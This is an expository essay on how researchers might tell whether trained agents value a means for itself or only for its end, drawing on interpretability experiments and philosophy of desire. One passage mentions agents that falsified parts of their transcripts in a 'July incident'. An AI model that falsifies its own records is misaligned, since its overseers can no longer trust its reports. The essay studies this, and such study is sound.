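Without discounting, an agent that picks up a token expects one reward of −2 and one prize worth 10, so the pickup is worth −2 + 10 = 8. If the prize becomes worthless, the same sum immediately gives −2. But if the trade closes, *M* still contains one expected prize, so the value stays at 8 until the agent has relearned *M*. The table shows what each kind of agent estimates a pickup is worth if it has found out about the change at the shop but hasn't picked up a token since.

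| Computation | Prize becomes worthless | Trade closes |
|---|---|---|
| Model-based | −2 | −2 |
| Successor representation | −2 | 8 |
| Cache | 8 | 8 |

Psychologists can test people for the same pattern. In the task that *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes, participants first see two sequences of three pictures, each ending in a different reward. They then see only the later part of each sequence, with the rewards swapped in one condition and the third pictures swapped in the other. Finally, they choose between the two opening pictures, which they haven't seen since the change. A model-based learner chooses correctly in both conditions, while a learner with a successor representation does so only when the rewards were swapped. People do have more trouble with changed transitions than with changed rewards, according to *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential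 mechanism for addiction*, which credits the finding to Momennejad and colleagues. They called it a "subtler, more cognitive notion of habit".

If an experimenter only stops the token from being traded for the prize, an agent still using the outdated link between them will keep pursuing the token, and the experimenter could mistake this for a terminal value. Devaluing the prize would correct the mistake, because the agent computes the token's worth from the prize's worth. An investigator should therefore change both the prize's value and its link to the token, whether from outside the agent or from inside it.

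### A procedure for devaluing the end from inside

The internal version of the devaluation test has five steps:

1. Find the representation of the end. Investigators usually train a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts some fact, such as the location of a chest, from the network's activations. A second probe that sees only the raw observation shows how much of the first probe's success comes from the network.
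2. Edit that representation so that the end counts for less, and leave the representation of the means alone.
3. Measure how far the agent becomes less likely to take the actions that lead to the means.
4. Repeat the measurement with random edits of the same size, to check that the agent isn't just malfunctioning.
5. Do the same for the representation of the payoff link.

This works even when the weights are frozen, and the agent doesn't have to understand a new sign such as a red light over the shop. To learn something new, the investigator needs an edit that leaves the agent aware of the chest but makes the chest worth less. An edit that only hides the chest from the agent would reveal no more than taking the chest out of the maze. None of the experiments below carries out all five steps, but several carry out some of them.

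### A maze network whose target can be moved

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines the internals of a 3.5-million-parameter mouse-and-cheese network from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. During training, the cheese was always in the 5 × 5 region at the top right of the maze. In new mazes, the network sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Three distances in the maze predicted which it would do with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese.

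About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids, or *channels*, of 16 × 16 numbers. The researchers looked at these channels and found 11 that were active where the cheese was. They then replaced the values in those 11 channels with values from another maze. When the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, this changed the network's most likely move at the fork between cheese and corner in 11% of 200 mazes, compared with 40% when the cheese was in different places. The channels therefore influence the network mainly through the position of the cheese.

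The researchers could also redirect the network by setting a single activation out of 32,768 to a high value. The network then often headed for the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better, and moving the cheese itself worked better still, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers had not found.

In another experiment, they recorded the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese, then subtracted it while the network ran. This made the network much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding the difference did not make it more likely to. The subtraction often had the same effect as stopping the network from seeing cheese at that location, so it is closer to hiding the end than to devaluing it. The maze also contains no means that an agent could value separately, only a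 route.

The method would transfer easily to *Keys and Chests*. An investigator could record how chests change the agent's activations, subtract that change in a maze with both keys and chests, and see whether the agent still collects keys. Running the agent in a maze with no chests would show whether the edit works as intended.

### Plans inside Sokoban agents

Sokoban is closer to the case we need, because it has means and ends. The player pushes boxes around a small grid until each stands on a target. Boxes can't be pulled, so a careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that learned the game by a model-free method. "Model-free" describes the training algorithm, but a network trained this way may still learn to plan.

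Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for each square, which way the agent would next push a box off it. Probes with only 160 parameters were far more accurate when given the agent's activations than when given the raw board. As the network computed, the predicted routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and the network dropped routes that turned out to be blocked. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, its plans improved.

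Finally, they edited the agent's plans in 400 levels they had built, 200 where the agent could walk a short or a long route and 200 where it could push a box along a short or a long route. They edited the activations to mark the short route as one the agent would never take and the first step of the long route as one it would take. Depending on the layer they edited, the agent solved the level by the long route in 90% to 99% of the walking levels and 56% to 81% of the pushing levels. With random edits of similar size, it did so in 28% to 34% of the walking levels and 4% to 32% of the pushing levels.

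*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes much of the mechanism in a network of the same design. Certain channels store the plan directly, so a high number on a square means a box there will move in a particular direction. Some weights extend each path square by square, starting from both boxes and targets. Obstacles produce negative numbers that spread back along a path and erase it. The network thus favours a push because a chain of squares connects it to a target, which is roughly what an instrumental valuation should look like inside a network.

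Neither group tested whether the agent values a push less when it values the target less. Bush and colleagues changed the route but not the target's value. Taufeeque and colleagues erased what 59 plan-storing channels had carried over from earlier steps, which cut the rate of solved levels by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels, some of which mark the targets, cut it by 10.5%. The smaller drop doesn't mean that targets matter little, because the network could see them again at every step. A better test would be to weaken the signal from one of two targets throughout a level and see whether the agent gradually stops pushing boxes towards it.

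Taufeeque and colleagues also found a preference that no stored number represents. Training penalised the agent 0.1 for every step, and the agent tends to choose short routes, but the numbers in the plan-storing channels don't depend on route length. The agent prefers a short route because it links box and target sooner and then suppresses the alternatives. The researchers exploited this to make the agent take the longer of two routes. An investigator could likewise find no number representing *w* in a network, even though the agent's behaviour consistently favours tokens.

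Reading a plan from an agent's activations is also much weaker evidence than changing the plan. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) trained agents to find food and water in a large simulated landscape. They could predict an agent's position at least 50 to 100 steps ahead from its activations, and they take this as a strong sign of planning. But an agent that acts from habit is also predictable, so agent H might pass this test. Probes can also pick up activations that merely accompany a plan. When Taufeeque and colleagues tried to redirect their agent's own movements, edits based on a probe succeeded 20.7% of the time, compared with 53.2% for edits to the channels they had identified directly.

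### Language models are harder to edit

A layer where researchers can read a model's goal may not be the best layer for changing it. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) studies models that, like language models, predict the next item in a sequence. A probe could identify the current subgoal anywhere from the middle of the network to its last layer, but steering the model towards a subgoal worked best from the middle.

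Arghal and colleagues met a similar difficulty with GPT-OSS-20B, the language model that made detours for a useless key. Their probes recovered a blurred map of the grid, in which the goal was usually close to its true position. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were the best available on the recovered map, compared with about 87% on the real grid. The best move is usually the same on both, so the model's moves could match the recovered map even if the model didn't use the information that the probes read.

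The researchers therefore also took activations from a grid where the goal or the agent was in a different place and inserted them while the model worked on the original grid. Replacing the activations in a single layer, at the positions where the probes had worked, had no effect. The model's choices changed only when the researchers replaced the activations in every layer at once, either where the model reads the grid or just before it gives its answer. Replacing every layer's activations where the model reads the grid is nearly the same as showing it a different grid, so it shows little that a behavioural test wouldn't. Arghal and colleagues leave the causal link as an open problem.

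Even without a successful edit, the recovered maps could help explain the detours. If the model goes for the key in a grid with no door but still represents a door, it may be getting the key to open that door.

### The policy and the critic may disagree

Many agents contain a part that outputs a value. For example, the agents in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* have an *actor*, which is the policy, and a *critic*, which is a value function. Training uses the critic's estimates to improve the actor. An investigator might try to learn what the agent values by comparing the critic's estimates for situations with and without the means.

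In CoinRun, this would have given the wrong answer. The researchers compared the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference, so the critic had apparently learned to value reaching the end wall. The researchers then made the wall permeable. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, so an actor with the same goal should have stopped there or come back. But in all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it kept moving right.

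The two goals always coincided during training because the agent could not go past the wall. The actor and the critic settled on different proxies that fitted the same experience. A reading from the critic can suggest what the agent values, but the actor chooses the actions, so the investigator has to measure the effect of an edit on the actor. A terminal value for keys could likewise appear in the critic but not in the behaviour, or the reverse.

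The critic and the actor don't always diverge. Taufeeque and colleagues think the critic in their Sokoban agent probably counts the squares in the plan that the actor follows. But *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (2026) finds that, even when value estimates are reliable, a representation of goals that is good for estimating value is not the best one for choosing actions.

### What the representation stands for

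An investigator who finds a representation also has to decide what it represents, and the obvious label may be wrong. For example, the maze agents that learned to reach a yellow line later chose a yellow gem over a red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek, who trained over 1,000 agents, traced most of this apparent preference for colour over shape to the colour channel through which an agent had learned to find the line. On a black background, agents split roughly evenly between preferring a red line and a green one.

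The channel is only part of the explanation. Agents' choices between red and green lines accounted for 56% of the variation in how strongly they preferred the yellow gem to the red line. One agent liked the green line best, then the red line, then the yellow gem, so shape probably mattered to it too. Someone who found the relevant activations in one of these networks and labelled them "yellow" would have predicted its choices badly. Labelling activations "key" could lead to the same mistake.

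Rajcic and Søgaard believe that such problems undermine internal tests in general. Different systems, or different parts of one system, may pursue the same goal through different mechanisms, so there may be no internal state that marks the goal. Part of the goal may also lie outside the system. For example, a mouse can be looking for cheese when all it represents is something yellow. To support their case, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and trained classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance.

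That experiment is little evidence for or against the procedure above. Two networks can compute the same thing with very different weights, so classifying networks by comparing their raw weights is hard even if each network represents its goal clearly. Rajcic and Søgaard also didn't look at activations or change anything inside the networks. Mini and colleagues and Bush and colleagues compared a single network's behaviour before and after an edit, which can work regardless of how other networks pursue the same goal.

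This is also the best reply to the argument about different mechanisms. To find out whether a key has instrumental value for an agent, we need to know whether the agent's readiness to fetch the key depends on its representation of what the key leads to, whatever form that takes. The representation doesn't have to be one that all chest-seekers share, and we don't need a complete description of the end. If the agent stops wanting keys when an edit removes its representation of "something yellow and square", its interest in keys depended on that representation, even if we would have called the thing a chest. Whether such a dependence settles what a value is, or is only evidence about it, is a separate question.

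The objection is stronger when an edit has no effect. Suppose an investigator edits the representation of the chest, but the agent actually wants the flash on the screen when a chest opens. The edit won't change its interest in keys, and the investigator may conclude that keys have terminal value. The same mistake could happen if the network represents the chest in a second place, as the maze network apparently did with cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard also point to research by El-Gaby and colleagues, who found that mice keep track of their progress through a task without needing to represent the goal explicitly. An agent like that may have no separate representation of the end to edit. If editing the end reduces the agent's interest in the means, and random edits don't, that is good evidence of instrumental value. But a lack of effect supports terminal value only as far as we can trust that the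 investigator found the end.

### What stated reasons add

Language models often write out their reasoning before they act. When a model writes that it needs a key to open a door, it names a possible end and a payoff link, so the investigator knows what to look for in the activations. The investigator can also apply the devaluation procedure to the text, for example by replacing the sentence about the door with a statement that the key opens nothing, then letting the model continue and seeing whether it still fetches the key. A comparison run should reword the original sentence without changing its meaning, because the interruption alone may change the model's behavior.

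If the model no longer fetches the key, its written reason probably contributed to the decision. If it still fetches the key, it may have decided before it wrote anything, or worked out the answer outside the written reasoning. In experiments by Arghal and colleagues, the best probe predicted the model's next move correctly 41.5% of the time before the model had reasoned and 66.5% of the time afterwards. Accuracy at recovering the map of the grid fell from about 75% to 60%. The model therefore seems to settle at least some of its choices while it reasons, which makes its written reasons more likely to be part of the cause.

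Written reasons can be incomplete, though. Guessing among the four possible moves would be right 25% of the time, so the 41.5% figure suggests that the model was already leaning towards some moves before it wrote anything. If a model pursues money or information without mentioning a use for it, we can't take the omission as a sign of terminal value, because the model may have worked out the use without writing it down. A stated use is also less convincing if the model can falsify parts of its transcript, as some agents did in the July incident.

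## Decide what the distinction means where no test can be run

Every method so far depends on changing something, such as the trade, the price, a written reason or an activation. Now suppose that tokens buy prizes at the same price in every situation the agent meets until someone switches it off. Agent I, which wants only the prize, and agent T, which also values tokens for themselves, would behave identically.

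There are three main views about whether the two agents still differ. On the *operational* view, they don't differ if no behaviour would show a difference. On the *dispositional* view, they differ in what they would do with a useless token, even if neither ever meets one. On the *structural* view, they differ in what their interest in tokens depends on, and behaviour is only evidence of that.

### The operational view

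In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) describes how people constantly predict behaviour by treating something as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and expecting it to act accordingly. He argues that anything whose behaviour we can predict reliably and extensively in this way really has beliefs and desires, and that there is nothing more to having them.

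This seems too permissive. Dennett's own example is a lectern. We could say that it believes it is at the centre of the civilized world and wants to stay there, and we would correctly predict that it stays. Dennett excludes the lectern because we already knew that it wouldn't move and chose its beliefs and desires to fit. In a world where the trade always works, *w* seems just as unnecessary, because "it wants prizes" already predicts every pickup without adding "and it likes tokens".

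Rajcic and Søgaard criticise a formal measure of goals that has the same difficulty. It scores how well an agent's behaviour fits the hypothesis that the agent is pursuing a particular goal. They point out that in a maze without cheese, no route is better than any other for getting cheese, so we can't tell a mouse looking for cheese from one that is wandering. In the token world, the agent's behaviour perfectly fits both a goal that includes *w* and one that leaves it out.

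In *Real Patterns*, Dennett considers two observers, Brown and Jones, who attribute somewhat different beliefs and desires to a woman called Ella. Sometimes Brown predicts her behaviour better and sometimes Jones does, and neither can improve by studying the failures. Dennett thinks both may have found real patterns, with no deeper fact to settle which beliefs are really hers. He contrasts this with the view of the philosopher Donald Davidson, who compares rival interpretations to Fahrenheit and Celsius, two ways of reporting the same temperature.

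Davidson's comparison fits a repaid worth, because a repaid worth leaves the best policy unchanged in every environment. Amin and Singh likewise treat behaviourally equivalent reward functions as different representations of the same incentives. But agent T's *w* changes what T would do if the trade closed, so T isn't just agent I described another way.

The operational view therefore has to specify which behaviour counts. If only actual behaviour counts, agents I and T don't differ. But Dennett's own argument also relies on facts about what would have happened. He imagines Martians who can predict a stockbroker's every movement from physics alone, and argues that they would still miss something objective if they didn't see that countless other movements would have placed the same order. If such facts count for the stockbroker, then what an agent would do with a useless token should count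 too. On this reading, the operational view dismisses the repaid worth but keeps the difference between agents I and T.

Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (1993), adds that we should say an animal is seeking food only if it does so in many ways, in response to different sensory inputs, and no single mechanism explains the same range of behaviour. This is a good reason not to attribute desires to agent H, which follows one rule about tokens within reach. It doesn't help distinguish agent I from agent T, since both could find tokens in many ways.

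### The dispositional view

A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. Similarly, agent T is disposed to pay 2 for a useless token and agent I isn't, whatever situations they meet. With artificial agents, we can often check this by running a copy in a simulation. If the copy pays 2 for a useless token, the original would do the same in the same circumstances, even if the shop never closes during its lifetime. So we can usually test what an artificial agent would do in a situation it will never meet.

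Philosophers have found two complications with dispositions that also apply to agents. First, a glass packed in foam is still fragile, but it won't break when dropped. Similarly, an agent that likes tokens may leave them alone because a rule forbids taking them. Second, C. B. Martin imagined a dead wire attached to a device that makes it live whenever something touches it, so anyone who tests the wire by touch will find it live. An agent that keeps learning can also change under test, because each useless token reduces the cached value that the experimenter is trying to measure. Freezing the copy's weights prevents this.

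A more serious problem is that an agent can also take useless tokens out of habit, or because of a cached value or a mistaken belief. The dispositional view therefore needs a whole set of dispositions. Even this can fail, because in a frozen agent none of the behavioural tests described earlier can distinguish a cached value from a terminal value for tokens alone. To say how they differ, we have to ask what the agent's interest in tokens depends on.

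### The structural view and the debate about altruism

Philosophers have worked out this idea most fully for people. Since Thomas Hobbes in the seventeenth century, they have argued about whether anyone ever cares about others except for their own benefit. In their 1998 book *Unto Others*, the philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson described the dispute as one about ultimate and instrumental desires. We have an ultimate desire for something when we want it for its own sake, and an instrumental desire for it when we want it because we think it will lead to something else we want.

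In *Evolution, altruism and cognitive architecture*, the philosopher Stephen Stich (2006) makes the distinction precise by treating practical reasoning as a causal process in which a desire and a belief together produce or sustain a new desire. If you want an espresso and believe the café on the corner sells the best one, you come to want to go to the café. That desire is instrumental. An ultimate desire is one that no such reasoning produces or sustains. Some desires must be ultimate, because otherwise the chain of reasons would run in a circle or never end.

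Egoists accept that people want others to do well, but hold that this desire is always instrumental. For example, a parent might help a child only to avoid feeling bad. We can rarely test this in everyday life, because a parent who helps usually feels better.

The psychologist Daniel Batson defends the opposite view. In *Evidence for Altruism*, Batson and Shaw (1991) call it the empathy-altruism hypothesis, which holds that empathy for someone produces a motive whose ultimate goal is to benefit that person. In 1981, Batson and colleagues tested it by offering people another way to stop feeling bad. One at a time, 44 students watched a young woman called Elaine appear to receive electric shocks over up to ten trials. She was an actress on videotape. Some students had to watch only the first two trials, so they could easily escape the sight of her suffering. The others expected to watch to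 the end.

To vary empathy, the researchers gave each student a questionnaire that Elaine had supposedly completed, showing values and interests either like or unlike the student's own. After the second trial, with Elaine in obvious distress, the experimenter asked whether the student would take her place. The table shows how many of the 11 students in each group agreed.

| | Easy escape | Difficult escape |
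|---|---|---|
| Elaine unlike the student | 18% | 64% |
| Elaine like the student | 91% | 82% |

Leaving resembles the button in the token task that gives the prize without a token. A student who only wants relief can get it by walking away, which is much easier than taking the shocks. Most students who had little in common with Elaine did walk away when they could, while nearly all of those who resembled her stayed to help. In-Mind's *Altruism* describes more than half a dozen experiments that use this logic. People with little empathic concern consistently help less when escape is easy.

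In the 1981 experiment, the crucial comparison is between 10 out of 11 students and 9 out of 11. With groups this small, the experiment could easily have missed a true fall from 90% to 70%. The result suggests that relief was not the main reason these students helped, but they might still have wanted it.

Leaving the room may also not bring relief. A student who walks out can still remember Elaine, feel guilty or worry about what the experimenter thinks. Cialdini, Brown and colleagues (1997) note that Batson's group and others later tested social disapproval, guilt and shame as explanations, and found evidence against each. Cialdini and colleagues proposed another explanation, which is that people who feel empathy see part of themselves in the other person, so they are partly helping themselves when they help that person.

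An egoist can always suggest one more hidden payoff. Stich (2016), in *Why there might not be an evolutionary explanation for psychological altruism*, calls Batson's case the most careful and systematic one available, but isn't entirely convinced that it rules out every alternative. An investigator who finds an agent collecting useless tokens is in the same position. Each payoff the tests exclude makes terminal value more plausible, but nobody can be sure the list is complete.

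### A belief that evidence cannot shift

Sober and Wilson also used evolution to argue for altruism. If parents looked after their children only because they believed it would make them feel better, a parent who tried it and felt no better would have a reason to stop. A parent with an ultimate desire for the child's welfare would carry on, so natural selection should favour the ultimate desire as more reliable. The instrumental desire would persist as reliably only if the parent were "trapped by an unalterable illusion."

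In the 2006 paper, Stich replies that minds contain many similar states. Speakers follow unconscious rules of grammar, and adopting a mistaken theory of grammar doesn't change how they speak. The psychologists Susan Carey and Elizabeth Spelke argue that innate assumptions about physical objects still affect people who have learned theories that contradict them. Stich calls these states *sub-doxastic*. They work like beliefs in some kinds of reasoning, but other beliefs can hardly alter them.

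Perhaps a parent's assumption that helping the child will bring relief is a state of this kind. The desire to help would then be as durable as an ultimate desire, but Stich still classes it as instrumental, because the parent wants to help only in order to feel better. If so, natural selection would not favor altruism for its reliability. Stich concludes only that the evolutionary argument leaves open whether parents are egoists.

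The same thing could happen in a trained network. If its weights are frozen, evidence may not be able to change a link between tokens and prizes stored in those weights. An agent F (for fixed belief) might want only the prize but keep believing that tokens buy it, whatever the evidence. If the trade closes, agent F will still pay up to 10 for a token. An investigator who tested it only by closing the trade would conclude that it valued tokens even more than an agent T with a *w* of 3 does.

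Making the prize worthless reveals the mistake, as it does with a successor representation. Agent T then takes a token that costs 2, but agent F leaves it because its interest in tokens still depends on its interest in prizes.

If the prize also keeps its worth forever, agent F would never behave differently from a suitable agent with a terminal value. The structural view still distinguishes them, and I/T-style tests on a copy can't always do so, because the distinction also concerns what happens when someone changes the agent itself. If a developer removed only the desire for prizes, agent F would lose interest in tokens, while an agent that valued tokens for themselves would keep collecting them. The distinction is therefore useful to someone who wants to repair an agent, even if the environment never changes.

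One objection is that an agent may have no separate parts that correspond to a belief about tokens and a desire for prizes. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett rejects the philosopher Jerry Fodor's view that beliefs must be identifiable structures in the brain. He argues that a system can follow a sensible rule without storing it anywhere, just as birds' wings conform to the principles of aerodynamics without representing them. If a network works like this, there may be no fact about whether it resembles agent F or agent T.

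But the structural view requires only some dependence between the agent's interest in the means and whatever guides it towards the end, not beliefs stored like sentences. An investigator can look for that dependence by editing activations. Dennett also gives a reason to expect structure in complex agents. The control in a simple thermostat could regulate the water in a tank equally well. If we add vision, some knowledge of geography and the ability to buy fuel from the cheapest dealer, the device becomes much harder to use for anything except heating a room. Similarly, the more varied an agent's dealings with tokens and prizes are, the fewer internal arrangements could produce them all.

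### Means that turn into ends

So far we have treated each agent's values as fixed, but a desire may start as instrumental and become ultimate. Stich gives the example of Tom, a teenager who runs every day because he hopes to make the Olympic team. He eventually realises he will never be fast enough, yet he still wants to run every day and doesn't think running serves any other purpose. To prevent such changes, Tom's mind would have to keep track of the belief behind every desire and delete the desire whenever the belief changed.

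Stich argues that both sides of the altruism debate would call a desire ultimate if the person no longer thinks that satisfying it leads to anything else. This is his reply to a critic who might insist that any desire that began as instrumental remains so for ever. Such a purely historical definition would also be useless for trained agents, because it couldn't separate agents I and T, which have the same training record.

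In *Utilitarianism* (1863), John Stuart Mill wrote that money often undergoes this change. Money is originally no more desirable than a heap of glittering pebbles, but people come to want it for itself because it helps to satisfy so many other desires. The desire to have money is often stronger than the desire to use it, and can keep growing as the desires it once served fade. Mill described power and fame similarly, although he thought they also bring some immediate pleasure. He hoped that people would come to love virtue in this way, since a person who does will act well even when doing so brings no other benefit.

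The psychologist Gordon Allport based a general theory on such changes in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (1937). He argued that an adult's motives grow out of earlier ones but no longer depend on them. A sailor who first went to sea to earn a living may later become a wealthy banker and still long for the sea. A businessman who has had enough money for years may work until he is ill, or even risk his fortune, to carry on with his plans.

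Allport's animal evidence is weaker. Rats that learned an action while hungry often kept performing it when full, and rats trained on a long path kept using it for a time after learning a shorter one. Both results could be habit. In another experiment, a researcher put collodion, a sticky solution, on rats' ears. A month later the rats were still making many cleaning movements, although their ears showed no irritation under a microscope. This doesn't show that they valued clean ears. The banker's longing is harder to explain as habit because he feels it when he is far from the sea and from anything that might trigger his old routine.

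Even so, another payoff may remain after the original one is gone. The banker might now want the sea for the memories it brings back, and the businessman might want admiration. Mill held that a payoff remains even for people who love money for itself, who want it as part of their happiness because having it pleases them and lacking it makes them unhappy. G. E. Moore objected in the *Hedonism* chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903) that Mill could not say both that people desire money in itself and that they desire only pleasure.

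Whether pleasure counts as a payoff depends on how it is related to the desire. If a miser wants money in order to feel pleasure, the pleasure is a further end. A miser who would trade the whole hoard for a pill that gave the same pleasure valued money only instrumentally. But Mill also wrote that desiring a thing and finding it pleasant are two names for one psychological fact. If that is true, the miser's pleasure is the desire for money itself rather than something money leads to, so it doesn't make that desire instrumental.

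### Values that depend on the situation

*Shard theory*, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set out in 2022, challenges the choice between the two labels. According to this theory, reward strengthens whatever processes led to it, in situations like those where it occurred. A baby that enjoys juice may first learn to grab a juice pouch in front of it, and only later to look for one elsewhere. Over time, a learner acquires many such tendencies, or shards, each of which influences its decisions only in some situations. An agent may therefore place no single worth *w* on tokens in all situations.

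An agent S (for shard) might value picking up a token at 3 when it can see an open shop, and at 0 otherwise. If the experimenter closes the shop, agent S leaves a token costing 2, just as agent I does. If the shop stays open but the prize becomes worthless, agent S takes the token. Closing the shop both breaks the payoff link and switches off the liking that the experimenter wants to measure.

This is a good reason to use several tests that look different to the agent, but it doesn't make the labels meaningless. We can apply them to each situation separately. When agent S sees an open shop, its interest in tokens doesn't depend on the prize, so in that situation tokens have terminal value for it. People's values can depend on the situation too, and someone who enjoys chess only on holiday may still play it for its own sake.

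The evidence for shards in trained agents is also hard to interpret. The maze network that Mini and colleagues studied sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, depending partly on distances in the maze. Separate tendencies competing for control could explain this, but so could two constant values, since an agent with those would also go to the cheese when it was near and to the corner when the cheese was far away. To support shard theory, an experimenter would have to show that the value the agent placed on the cheese changed with the situation, for example by measuring how far the agent would travel for it in different surroundings.

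### Can a payoff link be unbreakable?

Even when the payoff link never breaks, as in the original puzzle, a means can be worth more at some times than at others. Suppose there is one prize, worth 10, each token has an independent 50% chance of winning it, and the agent must buy all its tokens before trying any. The first token is worth 5 to agent I. The second is worth 2.5, because it matters only if the first fails. The third is worth 1.25 and the fourth about 0.63, so every additional token improves the agent's chances, but by less than the one before.

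If tokens cost 1 each, agent I buys three. An agent T with a *w* of 0.5 also buys a fourth, which is worth about 1.13 to it. At a price of 2, both agents buy two. Whether they buy different amounts therefore depends on the price, and if the price varies enough, even a small *w* will affect how many tokens agent T buys.

Money is similar. It almost always buys something, but an extra day's pay matters less to a rich person than to a poor one, and the effort needed to earn it varies. Mill's observation about misers is a natural test of this kind, because it concerns people whose other desires are fading. The test is inconclusive, since an old person may save for heirs or for protection against illness. We would learn more from someone who had already provided for both and still gave up things they enjoyed to save more.

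Power also varies in usefulness, because it has substitutes. A leader whose colleagues already intend to do what the leader wants has little need to control them. A leader who still gives up a lot for control may value it for itself, or may doubt that the colleagues will keep their word. An investigator could check for such doubt by making the agreement binding. With an AI system, the investigator could guarantee that another system will finish its task, then see what the first system will give up for control over the work.

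Even when an end logically requires a means, we can test whether someone values the means for itself by offering it without the end. Nobody can finish a marathon without running the first mile, for example, but we can offer a runner the first mile without the rest of the race. This would be impossible only if having the means already amounted to having the end, and then there would not be two separate things to value.

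Other links hold only because the world has been a certain way so far. For most of human history, a sweet taste was a good sign that food contained sugar and would provide energy. In 1879 chemists discovered saccharin, which tastes sweet but provides almost no energy, and people have put artificial sweeteners in their drinks ever since.
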